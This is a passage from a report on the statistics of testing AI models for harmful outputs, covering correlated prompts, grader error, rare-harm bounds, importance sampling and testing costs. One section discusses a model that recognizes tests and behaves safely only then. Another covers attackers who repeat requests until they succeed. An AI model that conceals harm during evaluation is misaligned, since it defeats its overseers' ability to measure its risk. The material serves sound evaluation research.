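The pilot method's widened intervals still contained the true score only 76% of the time when the score was whether at least one of 16 attempts succeeded. That score is close to what matters against an attacker who keeps trying.

With 20 templates and a correlation of 0.1 between results from variants of the same template, adding variants can't give more precision than 20/0.1 = 200 independent prompts would. Testers need new templates to exceed that limit.

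When two models answer the same prompts, the relevant correlation is between the per-prompt differences in their results. A prompt that is hard for both models then adds no error to the comparison, and *Who Gets Named* treats shared prompts as an advantage for this reason. But the differences can be correlated too. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), distinguishing two neighbouring models required 432 questions before accounting for clusters and 13,621 after.

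### Asking the same prompt again

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can draw a refusal once and a harmful answer the next time. Testers can therefore get more data without writing new prompts. But answers to one prompt form a group like any other, and for $k$ prompts with $m$ answers each, the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{km}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

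As $m$ grows, this approaches $k/\rho$ and never exceeds it. The 2,400 answers to 120 prompts in *Who Gets Named* count as 407, and repeating the prompts forever would bring that to only 465. (The ceiling applies to conclusions about prompts beyond the ones tested. If those 120 prompts were the only ones that mattered, every repeat would help.)

The correlation between repeated answers to the same prompt depends on how a model's failures are spread across prompts. Suppose one model gives harmful answers half the time to 10% of prompts and never to the rest, while another gives them 5% of the time to every prompt. Both have a harm rate of 5%. For the first model the correlation is about 0.47, so 200 prompts can't give more precision than about 420 independent trials, however often each prompt is repeated. For the second it is zero, so each repeat adds as much information as a new prompt. An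 attacker who tries each request 20 times gets a harmful answer to about 10% of requests from the first model and 64% from the second.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave 876 harmful requests to four small open models 20 times each, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Temperature controls how random the wording is. Depending on the model, 18–28% of requests did not get the same verdict every time. For one model, Llama 3.1 8B, the verdict on a single answer matched the most common of the 20 verdicts 92.5% of the time. Using three answers raised this to 95.1%, and using ten raised it to 97.8%. When verdicts were compared only within the same temperature, a single verdict matched the most common of the five 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.

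A harm rate is an average over prompts, and testing each prompt once estimates it without bias. A prompt that draws harmful answers 30% of the time adds 0.3 to the expected count whether testers ask it once or average 20 answers. Labeling each prompt by the majority of its answers would give a worse estimate of the harm rate, because it would count that prompt as safe. Larsen concludes that testing each prompt once is insufficient, which is right if the aim is to classify individual prompts.

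*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) used fewer prompts and more repeats. Four models answered about 90 prompts, up to 100 times each, with five prompts from each of 18 risk categories. After 20 to 50 answers per prompt, more sampling did little to reduce the uncertainty.

Figures in a companion report, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026), help explain this, although it gives the number of prompts as about 225. With three answers per prompt at temperature 0, about 14.4% of answers failed, yet 81.7% of the pairs of prompt and model had no failures. If every pair had the same failure rate, only about 63% would have had none. Under a beta-binomial model, these figures imply a correlation of about 0.8 between answers from the same model to the same prompt.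 At that correlation, three answers to each of 90 prompts would be equivalent to about 104 independent trials, and 100 answers to each would be equivalent to about 112.

Testing with few answers per prompt does not underestimate the failure rate on average, for the reason given above, although the companion report claims that it does so systematically. Repeating prompts increases the number that have failed at least once. Those extra failures are useful for finding weaknesses, but a tester who wants a narrower interval around a harm rate should usually look for new prompts first.

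### Prompts, answers and campaigns

Repeats can also make it unclear what a published count refers to. Kaur examines an early case, Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reports that the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal for 4 of 328 prompts. That is 1.2% of prompts, with an exact 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But the testers had sampled five answers to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful answers.

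The rate per answer matters more for deployment than the rate per prompt, because users receive answers. If a prompt counted as harmful when at least one of its five answers was harmful, between 4 and 20 answers were harmful, a rate of 0.2% to 1.2%. If a prompt counted only when its answers were harmful on average, the card may leave out other harmful answers. Kaur reviewed nine public disclosures about frontier models and found only one result with an exact numerator and denominator for a harm rate. None of the disclosures reported how the trials were correlated.

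Independent trials are especially easy to miscount in expert red teaming. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each shaped by the reply to the last, has run one trial. Kaur counts a second trial only if it uses a different operator or random seed and carries nothing over from the first. Simulated users raise the same problem. Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support*, ran 369 simulated therapy sessions with 15 invented patients. If sessions with the same patient had a correlation of only 0.1, the 369 sessions would provide about as much information about patients in general as 110 independent sessions.

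### Errors by the grader

Someone has to decide whether each answer is harmful, and in large tests that is usually another AI model. Let $p$ be the true harm rate, $s$ the grader's sensitivity (the share of harmful answers it flags) and $f$ its false positive rate (the share of harmless answers it flags). The rate of flagged answers, $q$, is then $sp + f(1-p)$, and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

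Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI graders. The correction works only if the grader flags harmful answers more often than harmless ones.

In the running example, the grader flags 7 answers in 200, or 3.5%. If it catches 70% of harmful answers and never flags a harmless one, the corrected rate is 0.035/0.70 = 5%, exactly at the threshold. Dividing both ends of the interval by 0.70 gives a corrected interval of about 2.4% to 10.1%.

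Without the correction, a larger test makes a model at the 5% limit more likely to pass. The model would appear to have a rate of 3.5%. The upper-bound rule is supposed to pass such a model less than 5% of the time, but it would do so about 17% of the time with 200 prompts, 80% with 1,170 and 95% with 1,940.

False positives have the opposite effect, and even a low false positive rate matters because most answers are harmless. If the same grader also wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, the corrected rate falls from 5% to 3.6%.

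Testers have to estimate both error rates by comparing the grader with human labels. Suppose the grader flagged 49 of 70 answers that people had labelled harmful. Its estimated sensitivity is 70%, with a 95% interval from about 58% to 80%. Even if a million prompts put the flagged rate at exactly 3.5%, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4.4% to 6.0%, assuming no false positives, and only more human labels would narrow that range.

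*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of peer review, includes this uncertainty in its intervals by bootstrapping, which means recomputing a result many times from resampled data. Each of 10,000 rounds resampled whole papers, drew new values for the grader's sensitivity and specificity (one minus the false positive rate), and applied the correction. The interval was the middle 95% of the results.

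The grader in that study caught 61 of 70 positive cases and wrongly flagged 3 of 94 negative ones. That would be far too few labels for a rare harm. The 95% interval for the grader's false positive rate runs from about 1% to 9%, so if it flagged 3.5% of cases, all of those flags could be false alarms.

If a grader barely does better than chance, $s-f$ is close to zero and the correction becomes unstable. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that intervals can then widen sharply. It also notes that reusing a grader's error rates when grading another model assumes that the rates stay the same. This assumption is doubtful for safety tests because a more capable model may give harmful answers that are harder to recognise.

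Some graders miss most failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that a grader checking an AI agent that handled customers' transactions detected only about a fifth of the failure patterns. The grader flagged nothing in one batch, and the paper argues that a reader without human labels couldn't put any upper limit on the true failure rate. If the grader were known to detect 20% of failures, flagging nothing in 200 prompts would give an upper limit of about 7.4%.

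Grading each answer several times helps little, because a grader tends to repeat its mistakes. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten gradings of the same item gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent gradings.

Changing the grader can shift the result by much more than sampling error does. Larsen had two AI models grade the same 35,005 answers. One classed 5.6% as compliance with the harmful request, and the other classed 8.3%. An ordinary confidence interval for either figure, treating the answers as independent, would extend about a quarter of a percentage point on each side.

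Such a gap comes partly from what each grader counts as harmful. In Broadwater's first report, Google's small Gemma 3N model had a failure rate of 5.4% when only harmful answers counted as failures, and 19.5% when other failures to refuse also counted.

The wording of the grader's instructions also affects its verdicts. Weng and colleagues found that rewording a safety policy without changing its meaning reversed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the usual variation between runs. A more capable grader, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no reversals beyond that variation. A written test plan should therefore include the grader's exact instructions as well as the definition of harm.

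### Prompts that don't represent real use

A harm rate refers to a particular set of prompts, and the choice of set can decide whether a model passes. In Larsen's data, requests for copyrighted text made up 13% of the prompts and had a compliance rate of about 46%. These requests alone add almost 6 percentage points to the overall compliance rate, so with a 5% limit the result would depend on whether copyright belongs in a safety test.

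Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries. On a measure of shared vocabulary, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another but 0.057 to the real queries. A second measure, based on meaning, gave nearly the same result.

This shows that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary use, which is expected because their prompts were designed as attacks. For catastrophic risks, it matters more whether the benchmarks represent real attacks, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

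A low harm rate in the test places no limit on the harm rate in use without some assumption linking the two. Suppose 80% of the harmful requests a model will receive resemble the test prompts, and the model gives harmful answers to 3.5% of those. Its overall rate stays below 5% only if its rate on the other 20% is below 11%, and the test provides no information about that rate.

Some harms build up over many turns of conversation and don't occur in any single answer. Steenstra and colleagues argue that harm in therapy usually develops this way, as a chatbot reinforces a patient's negative beliefs or damages the therapeutic relationship. A benchmark of separate prompts would miss this harm no matter how many prompts it contained, so they simulate whole courses of therapy.

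### Tests that fail to bring out the behaviour

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, for example with better prompts, more tools or more attempts. If the testers are less skilled or less persistent than real attackers, the measured rate will be too low. Larsen's study shows the effect of persistence alone, because it used plain requests without special attack techniques. Among the prompt-model pairs with at least one compliant answer, an attacker would need a median of only two tries to get one.

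Kaur recommends checking a testing procedure on a positive control, a model already known to have the dangerous capability. Suppose a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails against the model being tested, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine, since $(1-0.9)/(1-0.1) = 1/9$. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85% of safe models, a failure lowers the odds by a factor of only 1.5. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their procedures succeed on them.

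Contamination occurs when a model's training data include the test prompts or close copies. If a model has learned to refuse 30% of the prompts in this way, a true harm rate of 5% will show up as 3.5%, the same error as with the 70% grader. In capability tests, contamination biases the result upward, because the model may have memorized the answers. A model below a capability threshold may then appear to be above it, which is a false alarm and the less dangerous error.

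A model that can tell when it is being tested may behave differently in tests than in real use. Raman and colleagues propose a 60% limit on how well a model can tell the two apart. Suppose a model right at that limit recognizes 60% of tests, mistakes 40% of real conversations for tests, and behaves safely whenever it thinks it is being tested. It can then do harm only in the other 40% of tests and 60% of real conversations, so a true harm rate of 5% in use would appear as 3.3% in the test.

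Adding different kinds of tests may not help much either. Kaur argues that if a model adopts one strategy whenever it detects a test, the results all reflect that strategy, which limits what any combination of them can reveal. The positive control also becomes less informative, because using a reference model that doesn't hide its abilities overstates how well the procedure works on a model that does.

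### Allowing for these errors in the decision

Testers can measure correlation and grader error, so they can include both in the interval. They can multiply the interval's width by the square root of the design effect, as Qiu did, or use a bootstrap that also varies the grader's error rates. They often haven't measured the effects of weak elicitation, contamination and test awareness, so they must assume a size for them.

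Suppose evaluators judge that the grader catches 90% of harmful answers, that contamination hides another 10% of the harm, and that test awareness hides 10% of what remains. The measured rate is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, of the true rate, so it has to be below 3.6% for the true rate to meet a 5% limit.

If these biases turn out not to exist, the allowance still means that a model with a true rate of 2% would need about 670 prompts instead of 250 for an 80% chance of passing. Multiplying the factors assumes that the errors are separate. If a model recognises tests because it has seen the prompts in training, multiplying them counts the same problem twice.

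A safety margin, like the one Raman and colleagues build into their thresholds, can cover the same errors without a separate estimate for each.

Kaur proposes that developers publish how often their procedures elicit harm from unsafe and safe models, but concedes that the rate for unsafe models depends on how good the positive control is, and that the rate for safe models is even harder to estimate. Steenstra and colleagues consider current red-teaming methods "fundamentally incapable" of detecting the most dangerous risks in therapy. If they are right, those tests have zero sensitivity to such harms, and no factor can correct for that.

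Putting a number on this kind of error seems justified when someone has measured it under similar conditions. Otherwise, a precise factor can make a guess look like a measurement, but leaving the factor out amounts to assuming that the error is zero.

Developers can avoid part of this problem by reporting how much bias it would take to change the result. With 4 harmful answers in 200, the one-sided upper bound is about 4.5%, so the pass holds only if the test reveals at least 90% of the harm that would occur in use. With 60 in 3,000, the measured rate is still 2%, but the upper bound is about 2.5%, so the pass holds even if the test reveals only half the harm. The larger sample doesn't reduce the bias, but it takes a larger bias to change the result. Critics can then argue about whether the test reveals half the harm, and a positive control would give them some evidence.

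## Harms too rare for a clean test to rule out

For the worst harms, a 5% limit would be far too high. A model that receives a million dangerous requests a day and gives a harmful answer to one in 100,000 still gives ten harmful answers a day. A sensible limit might be 1 in 10,000 or much lower. In a test of a few hundred prompts, models on either side of such a limit will usually give no harmful answers, so the developer has to decide how much to rely on a clean result.

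### The rule of three

If a model's true harm rate is $p$, the probability that $n$ independent prompts draw no harmful answers is $(1-p)^n$. The one-sided 95% upper bound $p_U$ is the rate at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p_U)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_U = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small, and $-\ln 0.05$ is 2.996. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) advised surgeons to remember this rule when they read about an operation with no reported complications, and recommended it for samples of more than 30 patients.

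This gives the earlier bound of 0.57% for 520 clean prompts, and a bound of 0.14% for 2,100. Certifying a limit of 1% takes 299 clean prompts, a limit of 0.1% takes 2,995, and a limit of 0.01% takes about 30,000. Smaller tests often come back clean even when the model is over the limit. In a test of 520 prompts, a model with a true rate of 0.1% gives no harmful answers 59% of the time, and one with a true rate of 0.01% gives none 95% of the time.

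A test that allows no harmful answers also fails many safe models, as the 299-prompt test did. If the limit is 1 in 10,000, a test that allows some harmful answers needs about 200,000 prompts to give a model whose harm rate is half the limit an 80% chance of passing.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using an upper bound as an estimate in order to be cautious can backfire in later calculations. Suppose one model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts and another gives none to 2,100. Treating their upper bounds as harm rates would make the first model seem four times as dangerous, although the bounds differ only because it was tested on fewer prompts. The paper recommends a Bayesian analysis with a prior based on what is already known, because priors meant to be neutral can give different results. After 520 clean prompts, a flat prior gives an average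 harm rate of 0.19%, and the Jeffreys prior, another common default, gives 0.10%. These are about 19 and 10 times a limit of 1 in 10,000, so with a limit this low the conclusion depends mostly on the prior.

### How far a clean result shifts the odds

Kaur calculates how much evidence a clean result provides. The paper is a single-author preprint from APIsec Research Labs, the research arm of a security company. The mathematics is simple and easy to check, but Kaur assumes the harm rates because developers have published few measured ones.

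Suppose an unsafe model has a harm rate of $p_u$ and a safe one has a fraction $r$ of that rate. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is

$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-rp_u}\right)^n$$

With 520 prompts, an unsafe rate of 0.1% and a safe rate of 0.05%, this is 0.77. A developer who thought the model equally likely to be safe or unsafe would now put the probability that it is unsafe at 44%. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.073 and that probability falls to 7%. Setting $\Lambda_0$ equal to a target $\tau$ and solving for $n$ gives the number of clean prompts needed to multiply the odds by $\tau$:

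$$n = \frac{\ln \tau}{\ln\bigl[(1-p_u)/(1-rp_u)\bigr]} \approx \frac{-\ln \tau}{p_u(1-r)}$$

The table shows the odds that the model is unsafe, under Kaur's assumption that a safe model has half the harm rate of an unsafe one.

| Unsafe harm rate | Clean test of 520 prompts | One harmful answer in 520 | Clean prompts for under 5% false certification | Clean prompts to divide the odds by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
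| 1% | divides odds by 13.7 | divides odds by 6.8 | 299 | 915 |
| 0.1% | divides odds by 1.30 | multiplies odds by 1.54 | 2,995 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | divides odds by 1.03 | multiplies odds by 1.95 | 29,956 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | divides odds by 1.003 | multiplies odds by 1.99 | 299,572 | 921,028 |

A developer with even prior odds and a loss ratio of 100 needs the last column, whose numbers depend on the rate assumed for a safe model. If that rate were a tenth of the unsafe rate instead of half, the number of prompts required would fall from 92,097 to about 51,000. The false certification column doesn't depend on that assumption. Both columns assume independent prompts, and correlated prompts make a clean result more likely for an unsafe model.

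### The boundary for benchmarks

Kaur calls the most that a single result can shift the odds within a fixed budget the "evidential ceiling". For a benchmark, the strongest possible evidence of safety is a clean result on as many prompts as the developer can afford. If that number is $N_{\max}$, a clean result can multiply the odds by $\tau$ or less only if the unsafe rate is at least

$$p_{\min} \approx \frac{-\ln \tau}{N_{\max}(1-r)}$$

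With a budget of 100,000 prompts, the developer can halve the odds for harm rates down to about 1 in 72,000, and divide them by 100 for rates down to about 1 in 11,000. For harm rates below the boundary, Kaur wants developers to stop enlarging the benchmark and look for other evidence. Kaur doesn't claim that dangerous help with biological or chemical weapons is this rare, since nobody has reliable figures for how often models give it.

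The limit of 100,000 prompts is a judgement about cost. The preregistered study of simulated deployment described earlier was designed to use about 700,000 samples. If those samples were independent and all clean, the second boundary would move from 1 in 11,000 to about 1 in 76,000. The boundary falls only in proportion to the number of samples, so a larger budget makes little difference for harms as rare as one in a billion.

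Changing the definition of harm can help more. A stricter grader that also flags borderline answers will flag more answers overall, which could bring the measured event above the boundary. But the result applies to borderline answers, and the developer still needs evidence of how often they accompany the harm that matters.

### One harmful answer against a clean test

With 520 prompts, a clean test and a single harmful answer are equally strong evidence, in opposite directions, when the unsafe rate is about 0.13%. In general this happens at about

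$$p^\times \approx \frac{\ln(1/r)}{2n(1-r)}$$

If an unsafe model's harm rate is above this rate, a clean test is stronger evidence than a single harmful answer, and below it the reverse is true. At twice this rate, about 0.27%, one harmful answer is not evidence either way. At still higher rates, one harmful answer is evidence of safety, because an unsafe model would usually give more. With a 1% harm rate, for example, it would give about five harmful answers to 520 prompts.

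For very rare harms, a test with no harmful answers leaves the odds that the model is unsafe almost unchanged, while one harmful answer nearly doubles them. One harmful answer can't more than double the odds because Kaur assumes that a safe model has half the harm rate of an unsafe one. If a safe model had a hundredth of the unsafe model's rate, one harmful answer could multiply the odds by nearly 100.

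A harmful answer that testers can reproduce also shows that the model can give it. If the testing procedure has probability $\varepsilon$ of wrongly finding such an answer in an incapable model, finding one multiplies the odds that the model is capable by up to $1/\varepsilon$. Kaur warns against comparing this factor with the ratio for a clean benchmark, because the factor concerns what a model can do and the benchmark ratio concerns how often it does it.

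### The same limit in ultra-reliable software

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago. Aviation's limit for an aircraft system is one failure per billion flight-hours. By the rule of three, showing through testing alone that a system meets that limit would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, concluded that the methods then available could not validate such requirements for complex software.

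They also showed that finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns. In one command and control system, reaching an estimated mean time to failure of 289 units took 6,380 units of testing, about 22 times as long. Reaching 1,054 units took 74,364 units of testing, about 70 times as long. Testing tends to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, leaving those that rarely cause them. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of running time. Better statistical models wouldn't solve this, because the test produces too little information about rare faults.

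Repairing a program can introduce a new fault, so engineers have to run the changed program for a long time without failure before they can be confident in the repair. An AI developer who retrains a model after finding a harmful answer has the same problem, because the earlier clean results came from a different model.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini deny that they ever set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. Cheaper computers had since made much longer simulated tests feasible, which made it more important to ask whether the test setup and the program that checks the results could be trusted. The same question applies to AI graders. If the limit is 1 harmful answer in 10,000, a model at that limit would give about 3 harmful answers to 30,000 prompts, while a grader that wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless answers would produce about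 30 false alarms. People can check that many flagged answers by hand, but they can't easily find the harmful ones that the grader missed.

When the evidence falls short, Littlewood and Strigini would withhold the system, deploy it while openly admitting limited confidence in it, or set a less strict requirement at first. They object to requiring a tiny failure probability and then accepting weaker proof because nobody can demonstrate that the system meets that requirement. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its strictest level, while recognising that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

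### Procedures that separate safe models from unsafe ones

Kaur's way around the boundary is to use a better test instead of a larger one. Let $q_1$ be the probability that a red-team campaign draws harm from an unsafe model, and $q_0$ the probability that it does so from a safe one. If $n$ independent campaigns all fail, they multiply the odds by

$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n$$

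The campaign in the previous section succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, so two failures divide the odds that a model is unsafe by 81, and three divide them by 729. One failed campaign provides about as much evidence as 4,400 clean prompts when the unsafe rate is 0.1%. If the campaign instead succeeded against 85% of safe models, five failures would divide the odds by only 7.6, less than a single failure of the original campaign does. A high attack success rate therefore doesn't by itself make a campaign informative.

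A campaign may fail because the model lacks the capability or because the attackers weren't good enough. Testers can tell these explanations apart only if they have measured $q_1$ on a positive control, and they need acceptable models to estimate $q_0$. If testers can't measure $q_0$ well, Kaur suggests using an upper bound, which gives a cautious estimate of how much evidence a failure provides.

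Estimates from the controls have sampling error too. If the procedure succeeds in 9 of 10 campaigns against unsafe controls, the exact 95% interval for $q_1$ runs from about 55% to 99.7%. If it succeeds in 1 of 10 against safe controls, the interval for $q_0$ runs from about 0.3% to 45%. At the low end for $q_1$ and the high end for $q_0$, a failed campaign divides the odds by only 1.25 instead of 9. Developers can run a larger sample of controls once and reuse the results for many models, as long as the procedure works about equally well on each new model.

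This approach suits capability thresholds, where the developer wants to know whether skilled attackers could get dangerous help from a model. It doesn't measure how often ordinary users would receive a harmful answer.

### Sampling rare answers on purpose

Importance sampling makes rare answers more common during the test and corrects for this afterwards. The tester generates answers from an altered, less safe version of the model and gives each one a weight, its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The estimated harm rate for a prompt is then

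$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{P_{\text{altered}}(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

where $x_i$ is the $i$-th of $k$ answers and $h(x_i)$ is 1 if it is harmful and 0 otherwise. For example, suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the altered model does so half the time. In 500 attempts the altered model gives about 250 harmful answers, with an average weight of 1/5,000, and the estimate comes out at about 1 in 10,000. If all the weights were equal, plain sampling would need about 5 million attempts to match its precision. In practice the weights vary a great deal, so the savings are much smaller.

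Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied this method to five small open models and 313 harmful requests. They made each model less safe by steering it, adding a vector to its internal activations to make refusals less likely. To keep the samples' weights from varying too much, they also mixed in the original model's word probabilities or switched back to the original model partway through an answer. Their estimates roughly matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples per request but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate rates around 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples.

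Such rates are easy to miss. When Angell and colleagues took Llama 3.1 8B's single most likely answer to each request, 1.6% of the answers were harmful, but 74% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer in 10,000 attempts. Small changes in wording also had large effects. For one request, a harmless-looking rewording raised Phi-4's estimated harm rate from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk from a topic, and testers still need a large sample of wordings.

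The lowest estimates are the hardest to check. Angell and colleagues compared their method with 10,000 ordinary samples and left out requests for which those samples contained no harmful answers, so the comparison can't confirm a figure like 5 in a trillion. The method requires access to the model's weights and a reliable grader, and the researchers tested it only on single-turn conversations with models that don't reason before answering. The estimate can look precise but be too low if the altered model rarely gives some kinds of harmful answer that the original gives.

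In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) used a related method from statistical physics that needs only the model's outputs. They searched for unusually hard-to-read stories from a small model trained on children's stories. Their program repeatedly cut a story short, had the model write a new ending, and accepted or rejected the change with a bias towards unusual stories. They then weighted the results to remove the bias. With about as much generated text as ordinary sampling, the method found stories that were orders of magnitude rarer. Doubling the length of the runs still changed some estimates for the rarest stories by nearly their full size, so those estimates are probably right only to an order of magnitude.

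The search works because each story can be slightly harder to read than the last, which gives the program a way to measure progress. By contrast, a working recipe for a weapon is either in the answer or not. For harms like this, Dorman and colleagues say testers would need a proxy that rises gradually as answers get closer to being dangerous.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested several methods against known rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. An earlier study had measured these rates by running about 4 billion random inputs through tiny models and counting how often each word fragment was the model's top choice. Methods that searched for inputs often estimated the rarest rates as exactly zero. A method that recombined parts of the model's internal activations as if they were independent overestimated the rates,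 especially for the rarest events. Parulekar and Liu's own method estimates the probability of a rare event in stages, much as one might estimate a one-in-a-million chance by multiplying six successive one-in-ten chances. Its estimates were closer to the truth on average but more scattered, and some were far too low.

The staged method did as well as or better than the others when the scoring treated overestimates and underestimates about equally, but the method that overestimated did better when the scoring penalized underestimates much more heavily, as it would for a catastrophic harm. Unlike with a clean test, the rule of three doesn't apply to a zero from any of these methods, because the samples didn't come from the distribution that the harm rate describes.

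### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

Even if testers know the risk of each prompt they tried, users will send many more, and some of those will be worse. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how much worse. For each test query they measure the elicitation probability, the chance that one answer shows the harmful behaviour. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grow with the number of queries. If $Q(n)$ is the probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds, they assume that for large $n$

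$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

and estimate $C$ and $k$ from the ten riskiest queries in the test. Suppose $Q$ is one in a million for 100 queries and 1 in 10,000 for 1,000. Then $-\ln Q$ has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, and the formula takes off another third for each further factor of ten. The forecast is about 0.2% for 10,000 queries and 1.7% for 100,000, although no query in the test came close to either.

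To check the forecasts, Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries about dangerous chemicals and biological agents to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. Their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the factor-of-ten result, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

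Most of these tests used the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out other ways of giving the same help. In a smaller test with sampled answers, the forecasts were right three times out of four about when the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

The method assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as real ones and that attackers don't adapt to the model's answers. Jones and colleagues tested it on deployments up to 1,000 times as large as the test. They expect it to work for billions of queries, but a curve that fits at 1,000 times the test size may not hold at a million times. They leave uncertainty estimates for future work. Without them, a forecast has no upper bound, so a developer can compare it with a threshold only under the mean rule.

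Angell and colleagues used their own estimates for a similar forecast. They took a random 30% of 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests and used it to predict the worst-case risk in the rest. The predictions were accurate, but the test was easy because the second group was little more than twice as large as the first, and most requests probably had rewordings in both.

Attackers can also repeat a request until the model produces a harmful response. Their success depends on how the model's failures are spread across requests, as the earlier comparison of two models with a 5% harm rate showed. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models this spread with a beta distribution. Testers can't estimate this spread if they try each request only once, however many requests they try.

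## What more testing costs and when it is worth paying for

Another 200 prompts may cost a developer a few dollars, while another 200 participants in a biology trial could cost millions. Whether more samples are worth paying for depends on their price and on the chance that the result will change the decision about the model.

### The price of one more trial

The cheapest trial is a single prompt with an automatically graded answer. Its price varies with the model and the length of the answer, and the examples below use an assumed price of 2 cents per trial.

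Agent runs cost more because the agent calls the model at every step, often dozens of times per task. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) collected prices for five agent benchmarks in June 2026. One pass through the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, in which agents repair real software, cost $715 to $935 depending on the model. A pass through the 54 longer tasks of Commit0 cost $64 to $674.

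Costs also depend on the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and memory. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports costs from 8 cents to $32 per SWE-bench task on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares agents on nine benchmarks. The leaderboard cost about $40,000 even though it ran each agent only once per benchmark. *The Price of Progress* (2025) warns that such costs put independent and academic evaluators at a disadvantage. Longer tasks cost even more. One pass through *ResearchGym* (2026), which sets agents five AI research problems, can cost over $300 in model fees and another $360 in computing.

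Prices for expert red teaming are much harder to find. Raman and colleagues call it labour-intensive and more expensive than benchmarks, but give no figure. As an illustration, two specialists working for two weeks at $150 an hour would cost $24,000, and they might complete only one trial as defined here.

METR (2026) published an account of a human trial by the research group Active Site, in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks over eight weeks, some with AI models and some with only the internet. The trial cost $1.9 million.

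| Trial | Published cost | Average per trial |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified task (Shi and colleagues) | $715–$935 for 500 | $1.43–$1.87 |
| Commit0 task (Shi and colleagues) | $64–$674 for 54 | $1.19–$12.48 |
| AI research problem (*ResearchGym*) | about $660 for 5 | about $130 |
| Expert red-team campaign | none (illustration above) | $24,000 |
| Novice in a biology trial (METR) | $1.9 million for 153 | about $12,400 |

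The last figure overstates the price of one more participant, because most of a trial's costs are fixed. According to METR's post, adding another AI model for participants to use is straightforward once researchers have recruited people and set up the laboratory. The post lists the need for skilled staff as the main obstacle, since the trial took four people more than a year. Developers launched four new frontier models while the trial was running.

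Benchmarks have large fixed costs too. The same post puts the Virology Capabilities Test at an estimated $0.4 million and LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark, at $2.9 million. Later users can rerun a benchmark cheaply, but one built to show that models fall short of experts may stop serving that purpose within months. Rerunning a human trial requires new participants, and specialists are especially expensive. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed had recruited law students because practising lawyers cost too much.

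### The price of a narrower interval

An interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so halving it takes about four times as many trials, and halving it again takes sixteen times as many. If the measured rate stays at 3.5%, the Wilson intervals and prices are:

| Trials | 95% interval | At 2 cents | At $1.50 | At $132 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.7% to 7.0% | $4 | $300 | $26,400 |
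| 800 | 2.4% to 5.0% | $16 | $1,200 | $105,600 |
| 3,200 | 2.9% to 4.2% | $64 | $4,800 | $422,400 |

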